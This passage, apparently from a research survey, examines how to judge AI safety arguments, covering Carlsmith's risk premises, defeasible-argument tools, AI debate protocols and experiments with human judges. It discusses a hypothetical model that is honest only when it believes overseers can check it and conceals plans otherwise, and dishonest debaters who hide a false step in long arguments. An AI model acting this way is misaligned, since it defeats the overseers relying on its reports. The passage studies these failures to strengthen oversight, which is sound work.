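In another check, Carlsmith restated each premise as a reason humanity would be fine. Soares objected that this doesn't help, because humanity then needs only one of the six to be true. Someone who gives each reason a 50% chance will find survival 98% likely. Soares offered an argument in which humanity survives only if several things go right: at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and a competent research community. Multiplying moderate-looking estimates of 50%, 75% and 60% gives humanity only a 22.5% chance of survival.

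The same caution can therefore support optimism or pessimism, depending on which side has to satisfy a list of conditions. Carlsmith answered that people might survive without all three, for instance if a less competent community solved an easy problem. Soares's argument has an unstated bridging premise, "humanity survives only if all three hold", which also needs a probability.

An AI-written safety argument normally lists conditions for safety, such as P1 to P4, rather than conditions for catastrophe. If judges underrate the chance that all four are true, they will hold back safe systems more often than they should. That is less harmful than underrating the chance of a catastrophe. A developer who wants to know the chance of disaster should still ask judges for it directly and compare the two answers, because if they are inconsistent, at least one needs more thought.

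### Judges who read the same premise differently

Carlsmith and the superforecasters differed most on the disempowerment premise, which is also one of the vaguest. In the reviewer form published by Open Philanthropy, Garfinkel found it hard to give the premise a probability without a clearer idea of which worlds would count. Killing everyone would count, and so would a government of AI systems that imprisoned people. But Garfinkel could see a case either way for the world in Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, where computer emulations of human brains run the economy. Carlsmith replied that it depends on whether the emulations are human and how far people chose the outcome. Carlsmith considers it a borderline case if the emulations gained power through trades that everyone agreed to, but most people would have rejected the result on reflection.

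People could therefore give different numbers while agreeing about the future, or the same number while disagreeing about it. Definitions also mattered for timelines. The superforecasters gave an 80% chance that APS systems would be feasible by 2070, but only a 40% chance that artificial general intelligence would exist by then. Both estimates can be right because the definitions differ, but a reader who treated the two terms as synonyms would be badly misled. Soares said he was using a different idea of dangerous AI from Carlsmith's, and warned that this might explain some of their disagreement.

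Carlsmith also later described the sixth premise as substantially a matter of philosophy and ethics, and gave this as a reason not to defer to the superforecasters about it. A good record of predicting elections or wars is weak evidence that someone can judge what makes a future valuable.

Carlsmith gave this premise 95%, but admitted to not having thought about it very much. The main reason to doubt it is that the AI systems that took over might create a good future themselves. Carlsmith doubts the view, which some people hold, that any sufficiently intelligent system would come to share the right values. If a programmer builds a system to lose at chess, making it more intelligent won't make it start trying to win, or to reduce poverty. But Carlsmith also thinks that sharing power with AI systems might ultimately be the right choice, if people make it deliberately. Tarsney, an invited reviewer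 who gave the premise 80%, thought it plausible that people in such a scenario should have handed over power but had failed to.

The superforecasters working alone split into two camps on this premise. Nine gave it 95% or more, eight gave it 20% or less, and only four were in between. The median fell from 76.5% to 40% by the final round, although more people had joined by then. A median of 40% suggests mild doubt, which hardly anyone had expressed when working alone. Some of the low answers may come from people who forgot to assume the first five premises, or who read "existential catastrophe" as extinction. Others may reflect a real difference in values. We can't tell which from the numbers, so anyone who uses evaluative premises should ask judges for their reasons. They should also report the distribution of answers along with the median.

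### Finding the disagreement did not end it

Carlsmith mostly kept the same view after reading the superforecasters' reviews. Carlsmith didn't find their written arguments very persuasive, but became somewhat more sceptical of the original estimate because of their probabilities. The superforecasters didn't move towards Carlsmith on the most important premises either. Their median probability for disempowerment fell from 13.5% in the first round to 5% in the last, further from Carlsmith's 40%.

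A single good point can still change someone's mind. Soares argued that an AI system able to do a trillion dollars of damage could probably go much further, so the range in which it does that much damage and no more is narrow. Carlsmith sympathised and had already been considering revising premise 5 to reflect this. Judging the premises separately made it clear which estimate the point should affect.

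In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute looked for the questions that explained why sceptics and people concerned about AI disagreed. Neither group moved much towards the other. Their forecasts of existential catastrophe were about 20 percentage points apart, and the researchers expected the answer to one of the best short-term questions to close that gap by about one point. The groups' median forecasts of severe harm to humanity over the next thousand years were much closer, at 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned. Finding out where people disagree helps a research team decide what to study next, but the team shouldn't expect it to produce agreement on the conclusion.

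Carlsmith suspects that much of the disagreement is about how much weight to give each consideration, not about which considerations exist. One consideration, a general sense that detailed visions of the future usually turn out wrong, belongs to no single premise. Carlsmith tried to "hazily incorporate" this doubt into the six estimates, but readers can't tell how much it affected each one.

### When reasons have to be weighed

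The blogger Scott Alexander (2026) argues in *Your Attempt To Solve Debate Will Not Work* that nearly all real arguments consist of weighing considerations against each other. Alexander regularly turns down grant applications for tools that break debates into premises and conclusions. In one example, somebody opposes a COVID lockdown because lockdowns hurt the economy. Even if that is true, it doesn't establish whether the lockdown was a bad idea. One would also have to know how large the damage was, add the other harms, compare them with the benefits, and have some theory of what makes an outcome good. Even then, someone else could say that the real issue was civil rights.

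Alexander adds that arguments rarely depend on a false fact or a named fallacy, and that when people have to give up one fact, they usually rely on others. A panel discussion about AI risk that Alexander took part in came closest to explaining the disagreement by pointing to how much people trust theoretical arguments. Some people put a lot of weight on a theoretical argument that AI progress will become explosive, while others distrust such arguments and expect things to change slowly because they usually have.

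This is a serious problem for any method that asks people to mark premises true or false. Adding a bridging premise would make the lockdown argument valid, but the whole dispute would then be about that premise. Asking for probabilities helps a little, since it let Carlsmith's judges express partial doubt, but each judge still had to weigh dozens of considerations privately for premises 3 and 5.

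Some of Alexander's other objections don't apply to safety arguments. One is that a debating website has to attract people who enjoy formal argument, but a company or regulator can pay people to judge a safety argument. Alexander also allows that argument maps might help people who find it hard to keep a whole argument in their heads, which would include anyone reading a safety case of thousands of pages.

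A better answer comes from logics of defeasible argument, in which a reason normally supports a conclusion, but a stronger reason or an exception can defeat it. *ABDA-NL* (Bowers, Caminada and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that lets people use such a logic in plain English. It has strict rules, which allow no exceptions, and defeasible rules, which hold "normally". One argument can rebut another by supporting the opposite conclusion, or undercut it by giving a reason why one of its rules doesn't apply in the case at hand.

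Roughly, the tool accepts an argument if every attack on it fails, rejects it if an accepted argument attacks it, and otherwise leaves it undecided. People can give each defeasible rule or assumption a strength level, and an argument is as strong as its weakest part. A rebuttal fails if it is weaker than what it attacks, but strength doesn't affect whether an undercutting attack succeeds.

The main example is *Popov v. Hayashi*, a court case about who owned a baseball. The program builds 77 arguments and 24 attacks from a model of the case with 19 facts, 20 assumptions and 38 rules. One rule is that if Popov testified to having full control of the ball, then normally he had it. Another rule undercuts this one because Popov's testimony was inconsistent, which makes it unreliable but gives no reason to think that he lacked control. The program accepts that both men had a legitimate claim to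 the ball, but rejects the statement that Popov possessed it.

Here is how the argument about M might look, with invented rules:

- **R1.** If developers penalised every detected deception and the overseers are reliable, the model is normally honest.
- **R2.** If a model deceives people in tests where it appears to be unobserved, it is normally not honest.
- **R3.** If a model is far more capable than any on which researchers have tested R1, then R1 normally doesn't apply to it.

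If M meets the conditions of both R1 and R2 and these rules had no exceptions, the premises would contradict each other and so imply every conclusion. In a defeasible logic, the conflict does not make unrelated conclusions follow. If R1 and R2 are equally strong, the program leaves M's honesty undecided. Otherwise, it accepts that M is honest if a person ranks R1 higher, and that M is not honest if the person ranks R2 higher. If M also meets the condition of R3, R1 no longer applies, and the program accepts that M is not honest regardless of the ranking.

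A formal system can represent competing reasons, which ordinary premises and conclusions represent poorly, but people still have to weigh them. They have to decide whether R1 outranks R2, whether a rule holds always or only normally, and whether there are exceptions nobody has written down. Even choosing between a rebuttal and an undercut is a decision about weight, because an objection too weak to succeed as a rebuttal can succeed as an undercut.

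A ranking also shows only that one reason is stronger than another, not by how much. If one strong reason outranks each of five weak ones, it wins, although a sensible person might find the five convincing together. An author could add a rule for combining reasons, but people would then have to judge that rule. In the lockdown case, "hurts the economy" and "saves lives" would each support a conclusion, and most of the disagreement would be about how to rank them.

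People must also check the translation from English into formal rules. In ABDA-NL, a language model turns a plain-English request into a rule, the program tests the rule's form, and a second model call looks for differences in meaning between the request and the rule. The user then sees the rule in English and in symbols, and must approve it before it takes effect. Bowers and colleagues point out that two runs may produce different rules from the same request.

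The tool may help judges most by letting them switch off an assumption or a defeasible rule and see which conclusions would change before they commit to it. They can also change which rule outranks another and see the results. If the conclusion about M's honesty stays the same under every ranking the judges find reasonable, they don't need to agree on one; otherwise, they know which comparison to spend their time on. *ABDA-NL* presents a working demonstration, not an experiment, so it doesn't show whether people make better judgements this way. In the dispute on Alexander's panel, judges would have to rank trusting theory against trusting past experience, and reasonable judges would probably still rank them in opposite orders.

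## Having critics attack each premise

A judge may find P3 plausible simply because the best objection to it doesn't come to mind. An AI critic could supply objections, and the formal skeleton would show what each one does to the conclusion. The combined procedure would go like this:

1. An AI system turns the argument into a formal skeleton, and a program confirms that the conclusion follows.
2. A critic picks a premise and states a defeater, a specific reason to doubt it.
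3. The author answers the defeater, or accepts it and revises the premise.
4. The program checks whether the conclusion still follows and whether the premises are consistent.
5. When neither side has anything to add, a person judges the disputes that remain.

No publication found so far describes this whole scheme, so the list combines parts of several. The closest is *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), which suggests that AI debaters could prove their mathematical claims in Lean and debate the fuzzier ones. *ReviewScore* (2025) reconstructs peer reviewers' arguments much as GAAR does, and it includes a version of the fourth step, in which the model tries again whenever a check finds the reconstruction invalid, circular or unfaithful. In *Theoria* (2026), one model proposes an answer, another rewrites it as explicit steps, and several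 AI judges audit the steps. A filter removes pedantic complaints before failed steps go back for a limited number of repairs, and a scheme with eager critics would need such a filter too.

### One round on P3

Suppose the critic attacks P3 (M's kind of training makes a model honest) with the defeater that M may have learned to be honest only when it believes that overseers could check its answer. Such a model would have avoided penalties just as well as an honest one.

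The author accepts the point and narrows the premise. Let Chk(x) mean that x is honest whenever it believes overseers could check its answer:

- **P3′.** ∀x ((Pen(x) ∧ Det(x)) → Chk(x))

Z3 now finds the argument invalid, because P4 is about models that are honest without qualification. In the counterexample, M believes after release that nobody can check some of its answers, and it conceals its plans. To repair the argument, the author introduces Bel(x), which means that x believes after release that overseers could check any of its answers:

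- **P4′.** ∀x ((Chk(x) ∧ Bel(x)) → ¬Con(x))
- **P6.** Bel(m)

The conclusion again follows from the premises. The critic then objects to P6 on the grounds that M could work out that people read few of its answers. The author replies that the developers log every answer and could read any of them later. The judge receives this dispute and the full list of premises.

As with Rushby's switches, the program showed immediately that accepting the defeater broke the argument. In prose, the author could have called the objection a minor qualification and kept the conclusion. The new dispute is also more concrete, since researchers can test whether M behaves differently when it has evidence that nobody will check.

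But P3′ is still a claim about what training does to a model, and the critic has moved on without challenging it. A judge who sees only the dispute about P6 might assume the critic agrees with P3′. The record should show which premises the critic accepted and which ones nobody examined.

### Debate and the search for defeaters

In AI debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give an example from programming. One system writes a large change to a program, and the other claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first system defends the function by tracing through it. The second objects to one step, which relies on a software library. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the installed version differs from the documented one. The judge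 only has to look up which version is installed.

A judge may need to read very little of such a debate. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) consider a debater who writes out every step of a calculation and an opponent who can point to one wrong step. If the calculation has s steps, the judge needs at most log₂(s) + 3 bits to find and check that step, or about 23 bits for a million steps. This result assumes debaters of unlimited ability, so the opponent always finds the mistake.

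Debates between people have been messier. *Writeup* describes experiments at OpenAI in 2019 in which Barnes, Christiano and colleagues had people debate physics puzzles, such as what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with an air bubble in it melts. In free-form debates, the dishonest debater dodged questions and kept returning to the most convincing part of their case. The debates did not work reliably even when very capable judges spent about an hour on them.

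The researchers then wrote stricter rules, which resemble steps 2 and 3 of the combined procedure. Each side supports its position with two to four short claims. The other side can object to a claim or to the overall structure of the argument, and the first side concedes or challenges each objection. The next round is about one challenged objection. A debater can also question a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate. An author who wanted to use "honest" in two senses would have to choose one sense before knowing which premise the critic would attack.

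Safety engineers developed a similar practice. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, argue that developers should search for defeaters as systematically as they search for hazards, and record both. For each defeater, developers must either show that it isn't a real one or change the system or the argument. They can also write a countercase, an argument that the system is unsafe. Bloomfield and Rushby want developers to do this throughout development because outside reviewers usually arrive after the developers have spent months building a case in the system's favour.

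They also recommend asking how well a piece of evidence e separates a claim c from its negation. One measure is

(P(e | c) − P(e | ¬c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | ¬c))

The measure is close to 1 for strong evidence and close to 0 for weak evidence. Suppose M would have a 95% chance of answering 500 test questions honestly if it aims to be honest, and a 90% chance if it only aims to avoid penalties. The measure is then about 0.03. A critic of P3 therefore only has to show that the evidence would look almost the same if M were dishonest, not that M is dishonest.

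A valid argument restricts what critics can attack. *Beyond Natural Language* (2026) describes a formal language for scientific arguments, with separate rules for attacking a premise and for attacking a conclusion directly. Critics can attack a conclusion directly only if the argument's last step allows exceptions. If the argument is strictly valid, a critic with evidence against the conclusion has to use it against a premise, but may have no idea which premise is false.

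### A false premise that nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano described this difficulty in *Debate update* (2020) as the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater makes a long argument that contains a mistake, and neither debater knows where it is. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is wrong, but can only say that each step has a small chance of being false. A dishonest critic could say the same about a long, correct argument, so the judge couldn't easily tell the two situations apart.

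One of their examples is a valid argument, so a proof checker would accept it. Let F be a false conclusion. The author picks a statement A that has a 50% chance of being true, and offers two premises: "A" and "if A then F". Exactly one of them is false, depending on whether A is true. The author then picks two more such statements, B and C, and replaces the two premises with four:

- B → A
- (B → A) → A
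- C → (A → F)
- (C → (A → F)) → (A → F)

The first two premises imply A, and the last two imply "if A then F", so F follows. Exactly one of the four is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. The author can split every premise again in the same way, which doubles the number of premises but leaves only one false. After ten rounds of splitting, there are 1,024 premises, each with a 99.9% chance of being true. A judge who multiplied these chances would give the conclusion a probability of 37%, although it is certainly false. A random sample of 20 premises would have a 2% chance of including the false one.

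The same trick works in ordinary language, which is how people would write a safety argument. The author picks a claim that sounds relevant and would be about 50% likely even if the conclusion were false, argues for it, and repeats. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, they could build arguments like this for every physics question they studied, and these looked no different from honest ones. The honest arguments were also long, and two had about 30 claims each with less than half of the argument written out. Judges often had to be at least 99% sure of a single claim to reach the right verdict.

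A critic's failure to find a defeater is therefore weak evidence that a long argument is sound. Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust an argument only if it is short enough to search for mistakes, or robust enough that a few mistakes wouldn't matter. A skeleton with four premises is short, but the case for P3 might contain hundreds of claims, and any of them could be mistaken.

### Making the author find the critic's mistake

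Prover-estimator debate, the protocol in the 2025 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, gives the difficult job to the author instead. The author, or prover, divides a claim into subclaims, and the critic, or estimator, only has to give each one a probability. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low. The debate continues on that subclaim until it reaches one simple enough for a person to judge. The prover earns points for correctly predicting the direction of the estimator's errors, and earns more when the errors are larger. Those errors include probabilities that don't fit the ones the estimator gave in the previous round.

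Suppose there are ten subclaims, one of them is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever subclaim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimator is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover does the same thing with that subclaim, the estimator is off by about one point in the next round. The prover gains almost nothing, and the estimator never has to find the false subclaim.

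Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can compete successfully with a dishonest prover, on average over many questions, without needing much more computing power than the prover. The result holds only if the prover divides each claim into a small number of subclaims. The bound on the estimator's work grows roughly eightfold with each extra subclaim, so a flat list of thirty premises would be far too long.

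The protocol also makes it harder for honest provers to succeed. If a correct argument needs all its subclaims, the estimator can defeat it by doubting each of them slightly. An honest prover is therefore guaranteed to do well only if the argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer has at most a probability ε of changing, the overall answer has at most a probability ρε of changing. Suppose an argument claims that most studies find a drug effective, and two thirds do. At least a sixth of all the studies would have to be wrong to overturn the claim, and in this case ρ is 4.

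The first version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by its definition of stability. That definition used probabilities conditional on other subclaims. The July 2026 revision corrects the error by limiting the change in each subclaim's own probability instead. Stability matters only for accepting true claims. Without it, the estimator can still defeat false claims, but some sound safety arguments will also lose.

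*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler protocol. The argument's author states an answer for each subclaim. If the overall claim is too sensitive to mistakes in those answers, the critic wins at once. Otherwise, the critic picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument. Suppose an author falsely claims that most studies support the drug, and says that two thirds do. At least a quarter of the studies listed as supportive must then be misdescribed, so a critic who picks one of them at random has at least a 25% chance of finding an error. If the author had said 50 out of 99, a single mistake could overturn the majority, and the critic might have to check all 50 to find it.

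This protocol works for each individual question, not only on average, and honesty is the best strategy for each side whatever the other does. If the debate goes through d levels of subclaims, the critic catches a false claim with a probability of at least 1/ρᵈ. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it uses human judgement only by asking people questions and taking their answers, so the difficulty with sensitive arguments isn't specific to this protocol.

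### Are conceptual premises stable?

When a conclusion needs all of its n premises, as it always does with the smallest sufficient set, ρ equals n. For P1 to P4, ρ is 4, the same as in the drug example, so a short skeleton is stable enough. With thirty premises, ρ is 30. If each premise had a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion could have a 30% chance of losing its support, compared with at most 4% in the drug example.

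The problem gets worse with each level. Suppose eight premises each rest on eight subclaims, and the argument needs all 64. A single debate is then guaranteed only a 1/64 chance of catching a false conclusion, and at that rate, catching it with 95% probability would take about 190 debates. Reading all 64 subclaims would be less work. Keeping alternative lines of argument, as GAAR does, helps to some extent. If two separate lines of argument support the conclusion, with four premises in each, ρ stays at 4 even though there are eight premises.

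P3 may be stable. If it rests on a large number of experiments, two thirds of them favourable, and on the claim that their results carry over to a model as capable as M, then ρ is only 5 (4 for the experiments and 1 for the extra claim). But P3 fails the guarantees' other conditions. An honest author has to know the correct answer to every subclaim, and nobody knows whether the results carry over. The theorems also treat a person's verdict on the final subclaim as the truth, but if the judges share a mistaken view of what training does, the debate will reward arguments that agree with it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human errors among the problems they still want to solve.

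Debate also can't easily bring out some kinds of knowledge. Barnes and Christiano distinguish between what people know by reasoning in steps and what they know from seeing many cases. A researcher might rightly distrust P3 after watching hundreds of training runs but be unable to write an argument that a judge could check.

### Does criticism help human judges?

In the simple model of premise judging, good criticism raises d, the chance that a judge rejects a false premise. But it may also raise f, the chance that the judge rejects a true one, because a capable critic can make almost any premise look doubtful. Suppose an argument has eight premises, and critics raise d from 0.7 to 0.9 and f from 0.1 to 0.2. Acceptance becomes much stronger evidence that the argument is sound, because the judge is now 8 times as likely to accept a sound argument as one with a single false premise, up from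 3 times. But the judge now accepts only 17% of sound arguments, down from 43%. Experiments on criticism therefore need to include many cases in which the AI is right.

Early experiments on debate were encouraging, but many compared it with a weak alternative. Michael et al. (2023) and Khan et al. (2024) found that judges did better with a debate than with a single adviser who had to argue for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer half the time, so that trusting the adviser was no better than tossing a coin. Recchia et al. (2025) knew of no published test in which a method like debate helped human judges more than a modern AI adviser that was free to choose its own answer.

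Their own first experiment came close to such a test. Each of 192 people answered four difficult two-option questions with help from GPT-3.5. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both answers. That half was right 73% of the time and the others 69%, but the study found no significant benefit from the arguments. The model alone answered three of the four questions correctly, or 75%.

However, people who had read both arguments did significantly better on the questions that the model got wrong, which are the cases that matter most for safety. This analysis was exploratory, but Kenton and colleagues had found a similar pattern in 2024 with weak AI models as judges. Overall, though, the participants who read both arguments gave less accurate probabilities, probably because they trusted the model less and the model was usually right.

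*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) has the most detailed comparison of different kinds of help. People judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. The results below come from 280 sentences that an AI fact-checker was unsure about and judged correctly 60.5% of the time. One group worked alone, and nine others each saw a different selection of the fact-checker's output. Each group had about 72 people.

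People working alone were right 69.3% of the time. Of the kinds of help tested, only search results with selected quotations from the sources improved on this significantly, raising accuracy to 73.3%. People given this help did better when the AI's own verdict was right and no worse when it was wrong. People who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did better when the verdict was right but worse when it was wrong, so there was no clear gain overall.

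One group saw a short debate in which the AI argued both that the sentence was accurate and that it was inaccurate. The debate didn't mislead people, but it didn't help them either, even when the AI's own verdict was right. Jain and colleagues suggest that participants may have ignored it. A single written exchange is a limited test of debate, though, because the two sides couldn't reply to each other.

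One significant result among nine comparisons could be luck, but a follow-up with 264 people, some of whom had taken part before, supported it. Combining AI verdicts with those of people who saw the evidence gave 91.3% accuracy on the full set of 1,918 sentences, compared with 89.3% when people had no help. In a later round, as people gained practice, the evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made people less accurate than they were alone.

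This suggests that a critic of P3 should show the judge the relevant experiments before offering any verdict, although the experiments may be less conclusive about P3 than a web page is about a factual sentence.

Showing people alternatives isn't enough by itself. In the study by Shi and colleagues, one form of assistance listed three possible answers in random order, each with a short reason. People given this list corrected 20.6% of the AI's errors, compared with 36.7% for people working alone, though this comparison can't show cause and effect either. On a test of detecting deception, when the AI's favourite answer was wrong but another listed answer was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time. Each reason supported its own answer and included no criticism of the others.

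AI critics also miss errors, often because they accept too much of what they are supposed to criticise. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that in 85–100% of the reviews that wrongly endorsed an answer, the critic had accepted the first model's framing of the problem and checked the answer only against that. In 95–100% of the reviews that reached the right verdict, the critic had worked through the problem independently. In one pairing of two Claude models on abstract puzzles, about 40% of the proposed answers were wrong, and the critic endorsed roughly half of those but hardly ever objected to a correct answer.

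A formal skeleton frames the problem, so a critic that starts with premises P1 to P4 may check each one carefully without asking whether they are the right premises. It may help to have another critic build its own argument from the original question before seeing the author's.

*LLM DEBATE OPPONENT* (Ozaki, Nakagawa and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of generating counter-arguments on 100 debate topics. Asking for a counter-argument in one step worked better than using a series of separate steps, partly because errors in early steps carried over into later ones. The best method was a single request that took account of both stated and unstated premises. Experts and automatic methods rated the quality of the counter-arguments, but the study didn't test whether the counter-arguments made judges more accurate. The combined procedure has many steps, so errors could build up in the same way,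 although the skeleton gives the critic a list of premises to start from.

In *Multi-Agent LLM Debate Unveils the Premise Left Unsaid* (Ku, Shin and colleagues, 2025), two models debated which of two candidates was an argument's unstated premise. The debate improved accuracy because the models changed their answers in response to each other. Accuracy fell when each model had to defend an assigned position. This is a reason to let critics say they find no serious problem with a premise, instead of rewarding them for attacking every one.

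### Criticising the whole argument

An argument can have true premises and still mislead people about the decision they have to make. Suppose everything in the argument about M is true, but customers will be able to retrain M after release. P1 to P4 and the conclusion all describe M as its developers trained it. A critic who examines the premises one at a time may find nothing wrong, while a critic of the whole argument can object that it describes a different system from the one people will use.

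Barnes and colleagues saw this in their physics debates. A dishonest debater would often break a problem down in the wrong way, then make claims that were individually true but led to the wrong answer. The next round had to be about one of those claims, so the honest debater couldn't object to the argument as a whole. The researchers therefore added a question to each round that the honest debater could choose to argue about instead: given all these claims, which answer is better? The experts in Ought's study couldn't do this, because their rebuttals had to be quotations.

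When critics attack the whole argument, they can make vague complaints and the author can give vague answers, which is what went wrong in the free-form debates. An objection to a single premise is easier to make precise, and the program can show what happens to the conclusion if the objection succeeds.

A scheme could use both kinds. A critic names the missing consideration, and the author has to add it to the argument as a premise. In the example, the new premise would be "nobody will change M after release in a way that makes it dishonest", and the conclusion would be about M as customers use it. Bloomfield and Rushby handle gaps similarly, by adding a "side claim" that the developers must support with evidence. The critic can then attack the new premise like any other, and the judge can ask the developers what they will do to prevent retraining. Somebody still has to think of retraining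 first, which is more likely if at least one critic has read the whole argument and knows what decision depends on it.
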